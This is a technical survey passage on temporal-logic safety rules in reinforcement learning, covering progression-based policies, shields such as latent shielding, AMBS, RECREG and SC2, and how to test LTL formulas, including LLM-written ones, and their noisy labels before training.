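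Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, also treat avoidance as a hard constraint, because the agent cannot repair a violated formula later. Their system, GenZ-LTL, divides LTL formulas that combine tasks and constraints into subgoals of the form "reach this while avoiding that". It learns a separate multiplier for each state instead of one for the whole problem. With a single multiplier and a 5% limit on violations, an agent could break the rule every time in one starting position out of 20 and still meet the limit.

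On four of the more complex ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of episodes and violated the formula in 1%. LTL2Action, which gives a penalty of 1 and ends the episode when the formula is violated, succeeded in 12% and violated the formula in 17%. But GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes, reducing all the coloured zones to "reach" and "avoid", so the difference can't be attributed to its safety method alone.

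### When the formula describes a task

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses scLTL to specify tasks rather than safety constraints. Its system rewards the agent for getting closer to the automaton's accepting state. The distance from each state depends on how many transitions remain and how few of the possible labels allow each one.

These rewards can also give the agent a higher return for leaving the task incomplete. In the flag example, the agent can collect the blue flag in 10 steps but then runs out of time for the orange one, for a return of 0.39. Collecting both takes 20 steps and returns only 0.34, because the rewards arrive later and the discount factor is 0.9. If too few episodes succeed, the system therefore raises the reward for the moves that the agent has not yet managed. One such update raises the reward for the last flag from 1 to 101, so completing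 the task returns 13.85, while collecting only the blue flag still returns 0.39.

This method usually learned faster than earlier ones in tests on four environments with ten runs each. It reached a 100% success rate in most environments without random disturbances.

Given a violation formula, this system would pay the agent for getting closer to breaking the rule.

### Giving the remaining formula to the policy

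For a fixed rule, the agent only needs to know which of a few states the monitor is in, and a neural network can receive this as one input per state. If the formula changes from episode to episode, these inputs would change meaning, so the policy can receive the remaining formula instead.

According to *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018 progressing the agent's LTL goal after each step and adding the result to its state. Their agents could learn many tasks this way, but Vaezipoor and colleagues note that the agents couldn't generalise to new formulas and might have to learn a number of policies exponential in the length of the longest formula.

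LTL2Action (2021) trains one policy on randomly generated formulas. A graph neural network passes information along the branches of the remaining formula's syntax tree and turns the formula into a list of numbers for the policy. The agent receives +1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and either result ends the episode.

Seeing the whole remaining formula lets the agent plan ahead. In one example, two rooms each contain a blue square, but one also contains a green square and the other a red one. The doors lock behind the agent once it enters. An agent that pursues only its next subgoal, blue, picks the right room half the time, while one that sees F (*blue* ∧ F *green*) can always choose correctly.

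The tests used a grid of letters with more than 970 million possible avoidance tasks. LTL2Action earned an average reward of 0.98 both on new tasks like those in training and on tasks with the maximum nesting depth doubled from three to six. The reward dropped to 0.57 on tasks with three parallel parts instead of at most two. Pretraining the formula network in an artificial single-state environment, where each action makes one proposition true, sped up later training.

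The agent receives +1 only when the formula progresses to "true", so the choice of formula matters. Vaezipoor and colleagues give F (*red* ∧ F *green*) ∧ G ¬*blue* as an example instruction, but this formula has no good prefix, so an agent would never receive the +1 for following it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) concludes that this reward limits the method to co-safe formulas. The agent can still learn a pure prohibition such as G ¬*blue* from the −1 it receives for violating it.

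*Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite problem. It uses scLTL for robot arm tasks. Its system, HyTL, adds a reward when the formula becomes "true" and subtracts it when the formula becomes "false". The example task is to grasp a peg, reach a hole and insert the peg, written with nested F operators. Such a formula never becomes "false", so HyTL never subtracts the reward, even if the arm drops the peg out of reach.

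Researchers were still developing this approach in 2026. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the formula-encoding network as a policy in its own right, rewarding it each time the formula progresses. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) avoids progression because a single running list of what remains to be done hides how the agent meets the specification.

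LTL2Action performs worse than newer methods. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplemented six systems in one framework and trained each with ten seeds. The table shows average success rates on tasks that end after finitely many steps. StructLTL gives its policy a sequence of Boolean formulas that describes a path through the automaton.

| Environment | LTL2Action | StructLTL | GenZ-LTL |
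|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, a grid of letters | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, a robot among coloured zones | 43% | 95% | 100% |
| FrankaZoneEnv, a robot arm | 4% | 94% | 100% |

GenZ-LTL's results depend on its simplified observations. Without them, its success rate with the robot arm was 45%. It also handles one subgoal at a time, so it has the weakness that LTL2Action was designed to avoid. In one test, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts, and only a later subgoal determined which was right. GenZ-LTL succeeded half the time, while the methods that take the whole task into account generally kept high success rates with up to 32 subgoals.

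An agent can still fail often when its input includes the whole task. In a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, StructLTL succeeded in 92.7% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 70%. LTL2Action succeeded in only 44.2%, even though its input included every visit to a green zone that the agent still had to make.

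## A published case: scLTL rules in a shielded world-model agent

In 2021, He and colleagues built a learning agent whose safety rules were scLTL formulas. They chose scLTL because progression can check a rule during an episode with little computation. The agent learned a simulator of the environment and used it to reject dangerous actions, which reduced violations in most of the tests. But the only rules in the experiments were ¬*red* U *end* and its counterpart for a cliff. An agent can follow both without remembering anything, so the study is better evidence about shields than about scLTL.

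### Shields that look ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They construct the shield from a temporal-logic formula. The shield can either list the safe actions before the agent chooses or replace a chosen action that would break the rule. The designer must also supply a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety, which is hard to write by hand for a complex environment.

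A later method, bounded prescience shielding (BPS), uses the environment's own simulation program instead. Before each action, it runs the program forward for H steps and searches for a path without a violation. It can't detect violations beyond those H steps, so if a car needs four steps to stop, a shield with H = 2 can let it get so close to a cliff that no action will save it. The computation needed grows quickly with H, since five possible actions give 25 sequences of two steps but almost 10 million sequences of ten.

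BPS also needs the simulator while the agent is running, and a robot in a real building doesn't have one. Latent shielding, the method from He et al., replaces the simulator with a model that the agent learns from experience.

### From the formula to an intervention

The first component turns the rule into a flag, "safe" or "unsafe", for each step of a real episode.

The second is the world model. He and colleagues used Dreamer, an agent that compresses its past observations into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict how each action changes it. They added a neural network that predicts the flag from the latent state and trained it on the flags from real episodes.

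The shield then checks each action the agent proposes:

1. It takes the proposed action in the world model.
2. It continues up to the horizon of H steps, choosing further actions with the agent's own policy plus a little random noise.
3. It repeats this N times and counts the futures in which the network predicts "unsafe" at any step.
4. If the unsafe share exceeds a threshold ε, it tries other actions until one passes. If none does, it picks an action at random.

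Using the agent's own policy in step 2 concentrates the computation on futures that are likely to happen. The listed settings were N = 20 and H = 2 for the grid, N = 10 and H = 6 for the cliff, and ε = 0.15 for both. The shield therefore intervenes when at least four of 20 futures, or two of 10, look unsafe. (The description of the grid training instead has ε falling from 0.5 to 0.125, which would end at three of 20.)

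Twenty futures give only a rough estimate of an action's risk. Even with a perfect world model, a shield that blocks an action when at least four futures are unsafe would let through an action with a 30% risk 11% of the time, and block one with a 10% risk 13% of the time.

The agent alternates between collecting real experience, improving the world model and training its policy inside that model. Whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, a fixed punishment replaces the ordinary reward, so the policy should gradually propose fewer dangerous actions. However, the printed algorithm stores the agent's proposed action with the observation that followed the shield's replacement action. If the code does the same, the world model learns to predict harmless results for dangerous actions, and the shield becomes less likely to block them.

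A shield can also hinder early training. If the untrained network flags every state as unsafe, the agent can't explore, and the network never gets the data that would correct it. He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield gradually. In the grid, they left it off for 10 episodes, used it in every third episode up to episode 20 and in every second one up to episode 30, and then kept it on. On the fixed grid, agents trained this way consistently earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start.

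### Results on the grid and the cliff

In the grid, the agent sees an image and can move in four directions or stay still. It earns 100 for reaching a target and loses 40 for entering a red square, 10 for standing still and 1 for any other step. Episodes last 500 steps, and the grid is either always the same or newly generated.

In the other environment, a car starts 10 units from a cliff and has 20 steps. Its reward per step is higher the closer it is to the edge, but is −5 if it has gone over. The controls sometimes stick, so the car repeats its previous action. He et al. tested sticking probabilities of 10% and 50%.

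They trained each agent with five random seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Environment | Shield | Test reward | Test violations per episode | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | latent | 15,067 | 0.30 ± 0.76 | 1,262 |
| | none | 13,148 | 2.25 ± 1.60 | 2,306 |
| | BPS | 12,468 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated grids | latent | 8,084 | 4.50 ± 3.59 | 14,018 |
| | none | 6,825 | 33.7 ± 16.28 | 15,309 |
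| | BPS | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | latent | 8.57 | 0 | 58.2 |
| | none | 10.76 | 0 | 90.0 |
| | BPS | 10.50 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | latent | 8.10 | 0.18 ± 0.84 | 91.8 |
| | none | 6.63 | 0.54 ± 1.53 | 157.6 |
| | BPS | 7.10 | 0.22 ± 1.18 | 80.4 |

On both kinds of grid, latent shielding cut test violations by a factor of about 7.5 and raised the reward. It helped less during training, with 45% fewer violations than the unshielded agent on the fixed grid and only 8% fewer on generated ones. He et al. accept violations during training as necessary, because the network needs examples of them before it can predict them. BPS had no violations on the grids, since it could use the true simulator from the first step.

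The cliff results are weaker. With 10% sticking, the unshielded car never went over the edge in testing, so adding the shield only lowered the reward. With 50% sticking, the latent shield had the fewest test violations, but the differences are small relative to the standard deviations. BPS also had violations here, probably because several braking commands in a row can fail when the controls stick.

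He et al. also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns without a world model and limits the average cost of violations. It had far more training violations than the other agents on the cliff, despite training for five times as many steps. The table's CPO result for 10% sticking, 3.40 violations per episode with a reward of 7.56, can't be right as printed. If each violation is a step with a reward of −5 and no other step earns more than 1, the average total reward for a 20-step episode can't exceed −0.4.

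The comparison doesn't isolate the shield's effect, because the shielded agent also received punishments for interventions and its world model also learned to predict violations. He and colleagues think predicting violations may have made the model more accurate. Testing the trained policy with its shield off would have shown how much of the improvement came from blocking actions.

### What the logic contributed

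At each step before the episode ends, ¬*red* U *end* only requires the agent not to be in a red square. The cliff rule works the same way, so a program could compute every flag from the current state, without progression or any other temporal logic.

He et al. define the flag as a function of the environment's state alone. A rule about order, such as "no entry to the lab before disinfection", also needs the monitor's state, so the definition would not allow it.

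The violation counts also don't fit the formula. A violated formula stays violated, so a monitor that reports it once can't average 33.7 violations per episode. The program most likely counted each step in a red square, because counting every step after the first violation would give hundreds for an agent that entered a red square early. A simple test for *red* would produce the same count as a monitor that restarts after every violation, so the counts don't show whether the program used progression.

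On the fixed grid, an average of 0.30 violations per episode means that at least 70% of test episodes had none. The average of 4.50 on the generated grids doesn't show how many episodes were free of violations, because it could come from four or five violations in every episode or from 45 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine.

He and colleagues' written definition also doesn't match the counts. It counts a violation whenever the formula does not hold, so read literally, it would flag about 499 steps of a safe 500-step episode. But counting red steps directly avoids the formula's last-step gap.

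The shield also does not use progression. The simulated futures consist of latent states, and the network predicts a single flag for each state. To progress the formula along each future, the program would need the network to predict *red* and *end* separately. This would not improve the handling of these two rules, but it would let the same shield handle rules about order.

### Rules about single states, then automata

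The next papers in this line of work dropped scLTL. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) added safety critics, networks that estimate the cost of violations beyond the end of the simulated futures, and no longer needed to introduce the shield gradually. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general method, AMBS. Its rules are plain logical conditions on the current state. For the submarine game Seaquest, the rule is

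(*surface* → *diver*) ∧ ¬*hit* ∧ ¬*out_of_oxygen*

so the submarine may be at the surface only with a diver on board.

AMBS still uses temporal logic to specify how far ahead the shield must check. For a rule Ψ, it checks the condition P≥0.9(G≤30 Ψ), which means "with probability at least 0.9, Ψ holds now and for the next 30 steps". The operator P comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). If the check fails, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over. The 2021 shield searched through other actions instead.

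AMBS also samples much more carefully, simulating 512 futures. It allows for an estimation error of 0.09, so at least 99% of the futures have to be safe, and six unsafe ones trigger the backup policy. With the true dynamics, 512 futures give an estimate within 0.09 of the real probability at least 99.9% of the time. By the same formula, 20 futures guarantee only that the estimate is within 0.3 about 95% of the time. With a learned model, the theorem also requires the error in each predicted step to be at most 0.09/30 = 0.003, which is very hard to confirm for a video game.

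In all five Atari games tested, AMBS had fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, although each result comes from a single run. The reduction ranged from 427,476 to 10,936 in KungFuMaster down to 167,933 to 132,147 in the driving game Enduro, where an older agent without any safety method had only 108,000. (The paper gives latent shielding a look-ahead of 15 steps. That was the horizon for training the policy in 2021, and the shield itself used 2 and 6.)

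Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that the ordinary policy and the shield can work against each other. If a robot's shortest route crosses a hazard, the ordinary policy drives it towards the hazard, the shield brakes, and the policy drives it forward again. Penalising the ordinary policy for predicted violations helped. In one navigation task, AMBS with this penalty had 9,354 training violations, compared with 24,996 for an agent that used only an adaptive penalty, but its final reward was about 10% lower. Its training also seemed to become unstable in runs ten times as long.

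RECREG (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) again handles rules with memory, tracking the rule with a DFA and working with product states. The earlier shields simulate what happens if the agent continues with its own policy, whereas RECREG estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. RECREG can therefore let a car keep accelerating towards a cliff for as long as the backup policy could still stop it. The earlier shields might intervene as soon as the agent's own policy seemed likely to drive over the edge.

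To keep the total risk below ε, RECREG gives each step a risk limit, and the limits add up to at most ε. The proof leaves out the risk the backup policy takes. Suppose ε is 5%, divided into 1% for each of five steps, and every first action has a 4% risk. The shield rejects the agent's action, and the backup policy acts instead, also at a 4% risk. If the agent then proposes an action with a 0.9% risk at each of the other four steps, the shield allows them all, and the total risk is 7.4%. Subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from ε before dividing it among the steps would solve the problem.

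One of the Seaquest rules shows what the automaton adds:

G (*diver* → F≤30 *surface*)

The submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Checking only the current state can't enforce this, because the monitor has to count the steps since the pickup. Its DFA has 32 states: one for "no diver waiting", 30 for the count and one for "rule broken". The violation formula, F (*diver* ∧ G≤30 ¬*surface*), is in scLTL.

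Over five seeds, RECREG reduced the violation rate for this rule from 0.00179 without a shield to 0.00025. AMBS reached 0.00020 with a slightly lower reward, but the two results are too close to tell apart. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to these runs. The limit was 1% per step and episodes could last 27,000 steps, so the per-step limits could add up to far more than 100% over an episode.

The other Seaquest rule lets the submarine start at the surface without a diver, and restricts surfacing only once it has dived:

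G ((*surface* ∧ X ¬*surface*) → G (*surface* → *diver*))

As written, the inner G starts while the submarine is still at the surface, so even a first dive without a diver breaks the rule. Replacing the inner G with X G fixes this.

RECREG's results in small environments depended heavily on whether it knew the dynamics. In a miniature Pacman game with a required safety probability of 99%, the version that knew the transition probabilities reached 99.7% and earned almost the maximum reward. A version that learned its risk estimates directly reached only 89.4%. A third version estimated the transition probabilities first and reached 98.4%, but earned almost no reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same kind of shield with a different type of learned model.

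### Probabilities inside the rule

Unlike an LTL formula, a PCTL formula is true or false of a state, because it can refer to the probability of what happens next. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) defined a fragment of PCTL called CPCTL for safety rules and gave an algorithm that finds policies satisfying them. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) added a reward to maximise and a shield that enforces the rules throughout training.

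CPCTL formulas combine propositions, negated propositions, ∧ and statements of the form P≥q(Φ₁ Wc Φ₂). The operator Wc is a weak until that requires Φ₁ to hold at the final step too, so it has no last-step gap. "Always" is a special case. The rule in the experiments nests one probability inside another:

P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬*unsafe*))

The nested rule requires that, with probability at least q, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 60%. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of ending up on a bridge that collapses half the time, and is otherwise safe. It stays safe with probability 0.95, so it satisfies P≥0.95(G ¬*unsafe*). But it fails the nested rule for q = 0.95, because it avoids the bridge only 90% of the time, and stepping onto the bridge breaks the rule even if the bridge holds. Progression can't monitor this rule, because a single trace doesn't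 contain the probabilities.

SC2's shield tracks the minimum probability with which the agent must stay safe. If that minimum is 0.9 and the next action leads to one state 75% of the time and another 25%, the agent can set the minimum to 1 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, because their weighted average is 0.9. The shield allows only minimums that some policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy used in training then satisfies the rule, and that the best policy under the shield gets as much reward as any safe policy can.

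SC2 needs the environment's transition probabilities to work out which promises are possible, whereas latent shielding needed only the flags. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran SC2 on four small games and control tasks, the largest with more than 100,000 states, using three to five seeds. They report the rewards for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. For safety they rely on the proof, and they don't count violations or compare SC2 with another method.

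## Testing the formula and its labels before training

A proof like SC2's covers only the rule that the designer wrote down, and a monitor has only the labels to go on. If the formula doesn't match the intended rule, or a label doesn't match what happened, the agent can pass every check and still do what the designer meant to forbid. A designer can look for these faults before training in four steps:

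1. Write short traces by hand and decide the right verdict for each.
2. Compare the monitor with a plain-code version of the rule on every trace up to a small length.
3. Make sure that the events the rule refers to occur in test episodes.
4. Measure how often the labels are wrong, and calculate what that does to the verdicts.

### How often people get LTL wrong

Even specialists often write formulas that don't mean what they intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how people misunderstand LTL, and it used short questions about things like a panel of coloured lights. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later added LTLf and more groups of participants. The first three groups below were in the 2022 study.

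| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 40 students on a course about LTLf, in two years | 16% | 21% and 25% |
| 24 people from a symposium on finite-trace logics | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
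| 24 students on the same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

These rates may overstate everyday errors, because the researchers picked questions that had caused trouble before, and the symposium guests had 15 minutes set aside for the survey. But the formulas were much simpler than real specifications.

Several of the mistakes would matter in a safety rule. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, at some point took U for weak until. Someone with that belief would expect ¬*lab* U *disinfect* to be true of an agent that stays away from both squares. Students translated "red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row" as G ¬X X X *red* eleven times. That formula forbids red from the fourth step onward and places no constraint on the first three. For "red is on exactly once", 24 answers were F (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*), which requires a last red step but allows any number of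 red steps before it.

The most common mistake when writing LTL was leaving out a G. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mistake as the most common in an online tutor, where about 254 users got 23% of 2,261 answers wrong. In a violation formula, the equivalent mistake is writing *red* instead of F *red*, which makes the monitor check only the starting square.

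### Having a language model write the formula

Language models can translate an English rule into LTL, but their reported accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports 94.5% to 96.7% accuracy on three academic benchmarks with short, regular formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. GPT-5 mini translated 63% correctly and GPT-5.2 translated 83% correctly.

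*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from 1,475 formulas, most of them randomly generated and the rest rewritten versions of those. Each formula has four English wordings, giving 5,900 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 68% with instructions alone and 69% with a few examples added. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. When the formulas were reworded as instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48% right.

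A designer can probably expect better results today, because most safety rules are simpler than these random formulas and newer models have come out since. Some of the errors also came from the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the ones that every model got wrong and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points.

The kind of error matters more than the exact rate. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. The typical wrong answer was the implication that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. This never forbids the override, because when one of the conditions holds, the left side is false and the implication is true whatever happens. Similarly, the lab rule "The agent may enter the lab after disinfecting" could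 become G (*disinfect* → F *lab*), which is true of an agent that enters the lab without ever disinfecting.

Bayat and colleagues translate each generated formula back into English with fixed templates and ask the user to confirm it. This catches obvious errors, but their template for U is "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds", which a reader who takes U for weak until will probably misread too.

Concrete traces avoid this problem. The slides *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describe a program that takes several candidate formulas and generates traces that satisfy one candidate but violate another. A person marks each trace as acceptable or not, and the program drops the candidates that disagree with those judgments. People with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 decisions to work through sets of three to nine candidates.

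### Short traces by hand

A designer can do the same thing without special software. For "no entry to the lab before disinfection", these eight traces cover most of what can go wrong:

| Trace | Right verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| (no labels) | not broken | an empty log |
| ∅ | not broken | an episode that ends before the agent acts |
| {lab} | broken | a violation at the first label |
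| ∅ ∅ {lab} | broken | a violation at the last label |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ | not broken | an agent that never needs the lab |
| {disinfect} {lab} | not broken | the correct order |
| {disinfect, lab} | the designer decides | a station inside the lab |
| {disinfect} {lab} ∅ {lab} | the designer decides | disinfecting once, or before every visit |

The designer should fill in the middle column before running the monitor, because it is easy to rationalize the monitor's output after seeing it. The last two rows have no right answer until someone decides what the English rule meant.

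To check whether a set of traces is thorough enough, one can change the formula slightly and see whether any verdict changes. Prasad and colleagues' tutor creates wrong quiz answers from a list of such changes, each based on a known misconception. For F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*), the changes include dropping the F, turning X into F, and deleting either half of the conjunction. The traces ∅ {coral} {coral} and ∅ {coral} ∅ together expose all of these. Without the empty label at the start, the second trace would not expose the deletion of the first half, which leaves F X *coral*.

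### Every trace up to length four

With two propositions there are four possible labels, so there are 4⁴ = 256 traces of length four and 341 of length four or less, counting the empty one. A program can check them all in moments against a version of the rule in ordinary code:

```
disinfected ← false
for each label in the trace:
    if disinfect is in the label:
        disinfected ← true
    if lab is in the label and not disinfected:
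        return "broken"
return "not broken"
```

Ideally, somebody who hasn't seen the formula writes this code, so that both versions don't share the same misunderstanding.

The violation formula ¬*disinfect* U (*lab* ∧ ¬*disinfect*) agrees with the code on all 341 traces. The shorter ¬*disinfect* U *lab* disagrees with the code on 85 of the 256 traces of length four, those whose first non-empty label is {disinfect, lab}. Swapping the two "if" statements would make the code agree with the shorter formula instead. If the station and the lab are separate squares, none of these 85 traces can occur, so the designer can ignore the difference. The same comparison also reveals the last-step gap in ¬*red* U *end* and any verdict that progression reports late.

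Checking all traces of up to four labels is enough here to show whether the monitor and the code agree on traces of every length. If two machines with m and n states disagree on any trace, they disagree on one with at most m + n − 2 labels. The monitor for this rule has three states, and so does the code (not yet disinfected, disinfected, broken), so the bound is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

Rules with more memory need longer traces. For the 32-state rule about surfacing within 30 steps, the limit would be 62 labels, and there are more than 10³⁷ traces of that length, so the program should search pairs of states instead. It starts both machines together, tries every label from each new pair it reaches, and checks that the two verdicts match. With 32 states in each machine, there are at most 1,024 pairs, and trying four labels from each takes at most 4,096 checks.

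### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Verification researchers call a rule vacuously satisfied when it holds because the situation it covers never came up. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first formally defined this in 1994, for rules of the form "whenever p, then q" in systems where p never happens. Later definitions cover any part of a formula that makes no difference to the result. Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that hand-written tests of AI agents' work have no equivalent check.

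*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a version that works on a single trace. It takes a formula in positive normal form that the trace satisfies, replaces one of its literals (a proposition or negated proposition) with "false", and evaluates the result on the same trace. If the trace satisfies the changed formula too, that literal wasn't needed.

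A violation formula needs the reverse test, which replaces a literal with "true" and checks whether the formula is still false. Replacing the second *coral* in F (*coral* ∧ X *coral*) gives F (*coral* ∧ X true). This is still false on ∅ ∅ ∅, so the robot kept the rule only because it never visited the reef. On ∅ {coral} ∅ it becomes true, so the robot entered the reef and kept the rule by leaving in time.

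Counting the triggers is often enough. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test episodes without breaking the lab rule but enters the lab in only 12 of them. Zero violations in 1,000 episodes puts the violation rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But zero violations in the 12 episodes with a lab visit only puts the rate for such episodes below about 22%. If the agent will have to use the lab more often after deployment, the 22% bound is the relevant one. Training can make lab visits even rarer, because an agent penalized for entering the lab too early may learn to avoid it.

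A trigger can also be missing because of a programming mistake. If the simulator outputs the label *Red* but the formula uses *red*, F *red* never becomes true and the agent appears safe. The earlier tests would not reveal this mistake because they feed labels directly to the monitor. The designer should also steer an agent into a red square and check that the monitor reports a violation.

### What label errors do to a verdict

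Suppose the formula is right, but a camera supplies the labels and wrongly reports *red* in 0.1% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in a safe episode of 500 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A single false report is enough to make the episode's verdict wrong, because later correct labels can't change a final verdict.

Most alarms would then be false. If the agent enters a red square in 10 episodes out of 1,000, the monitor flags those 10 and about 390 safe ones. For the monitor to flag no more than 1% of safe episodes, the camera could make at most one false report in 50,000 steps.

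The chance of missing a violation depends on how long it lasts. If the camera fails to detect a red square in 5% of steps, it misses 5% of one-step visits but only 0.0125% of three-step visits, because it has to fail three times in a row. This again assumes independent errors. If glare hides the square from a certain angle, the camera may miss all three steps, and the miss rate for three-step visits could also be close to 5%.

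In rules about order, one proposition can excuse another, and errors in the excusing proposition have the opposite effect to errors in the one it excuses. If *disinfect* is missed, the monitor reports a correct lab visit as a violation. A false *disinfect* before any lab visit makes ¬*disinfect* U *lab* permanently false, so the monitor ignores any later visit. With one false report per 1,000 steps, an agent that enters the lab after 200 steps without disinfecting has an 18% chance of going undetected. Messages that arrive in the wrong order can cause the same errors. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones can produce spurious readings.

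The designer needs to measure the rates of false reports and missed detections separately for each proposition. This is easy in a simulator that gives access to the true state. If there are no false reports in about 150,000 safe steps, or 300 episodes of 500 steps, the designer can be 95% confident that the false-report rate is below one in 50,000. If there are no missed detections in 59 deliberate visits to red squares, the designer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%.

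Both measurements are worth repeating with the trained agent. If the penalty depends on the camera, an agent that happens to cross red squares where the camera fails receives more reward, and training will reinforce that route. If a network predicts future labels, as in He and colleagues' shield, its errors add to the camera's.

### Waiting for a second detection

The simplest remedy is to require two detections in a row. The designer can write this into the formula as F (*red* ∧ X *red*), or allow a gap with F (*red* ∧ X (*red* ∨ X *red*)), which requires two detections within three steps. With the same error rates as before, and independent errors:

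| Violation formula requires | Safe 500-step episodes flagged | One-step visits missed | Two-step visits missed | Three-step visits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one detection | 39% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| two in a row | 0.05% | nearly all | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| two within three steps | 0.1% | nearly all | 9.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two detections within three steps is better if violations usually last several steps. The monitor reports a violation at least one step after the first detection, which hardly matters for counting violations but may be too late for a shield that has to stop the agent. Neither version works if a single step in a red square is harmful. If entering a red square ends the episode, there is no second label, so the monitor misses every violation.

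Requiring two reports in a row also helps less when false reports come in clusters. If the camera's overall rate of false reports is still 0.1%, but each one has a 50% chance of continuing into the next step, this rule flags about 12% of safe episodes instead of 0.05%.

Alamdari and colleagues suggest resetting the monitor after each report, partly because labels can be wrong. Resetting doesn't remove false reports, but it keeps a single one from deciding the whole episode. For F *red*, the camera above would produce an average of 0.5 false reports per safe episode. A designer who knows this can subtract it from the average number of reports, but the subtraction doesn't show which reports were false.

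### Keeping a probability instead of a verdict

Much of the work on temporal logic in reinforcement learning still assumes perfect labels. Some recent systems instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the monitor could be in. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward machines, automata that track progress through a task and give out rewards. It builds on *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024).

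In their example, an agent looks for coffee on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. When it reports coffee, the probability that the agent has found some is still only

0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

because the agent is usually on one of the other 106 squares. The agent's policy receives the belief as an input, so it can act differently at 65% than at 99%.

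The same method works for F *red*. If b is the probability that the agent has already broken the rule and p is the probability that the current square is red, the new value of b is b + (1 − b)p. With two red squares and the same sensor, one detection raises b from 0 to 0.65, and three raise it to 0.96. But this formula assumes the detections are independent. If the agent is standing still and the same reflection triggers the sensor each time, b should stay at 0.65.

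The belief also rises slowly when the sensor detects nothing. Each step without a detection leaves a probability of about 0.0002 that the sensor missed a red square, and over 500 steps this adds up to about 9%. That figure is too high for an agent that has learned to avoid red squares, because the calculation assumes the agent is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid.

Parac and colleagues' agent also learns the reward machine from noisy labels. It performed about as well as agents given a hand-written machine, and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past. However, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain whether an episode has ended in success or failure. For a safety rule, this would require somebody who can reliably recognise violations, which the monitor was supposed to do.

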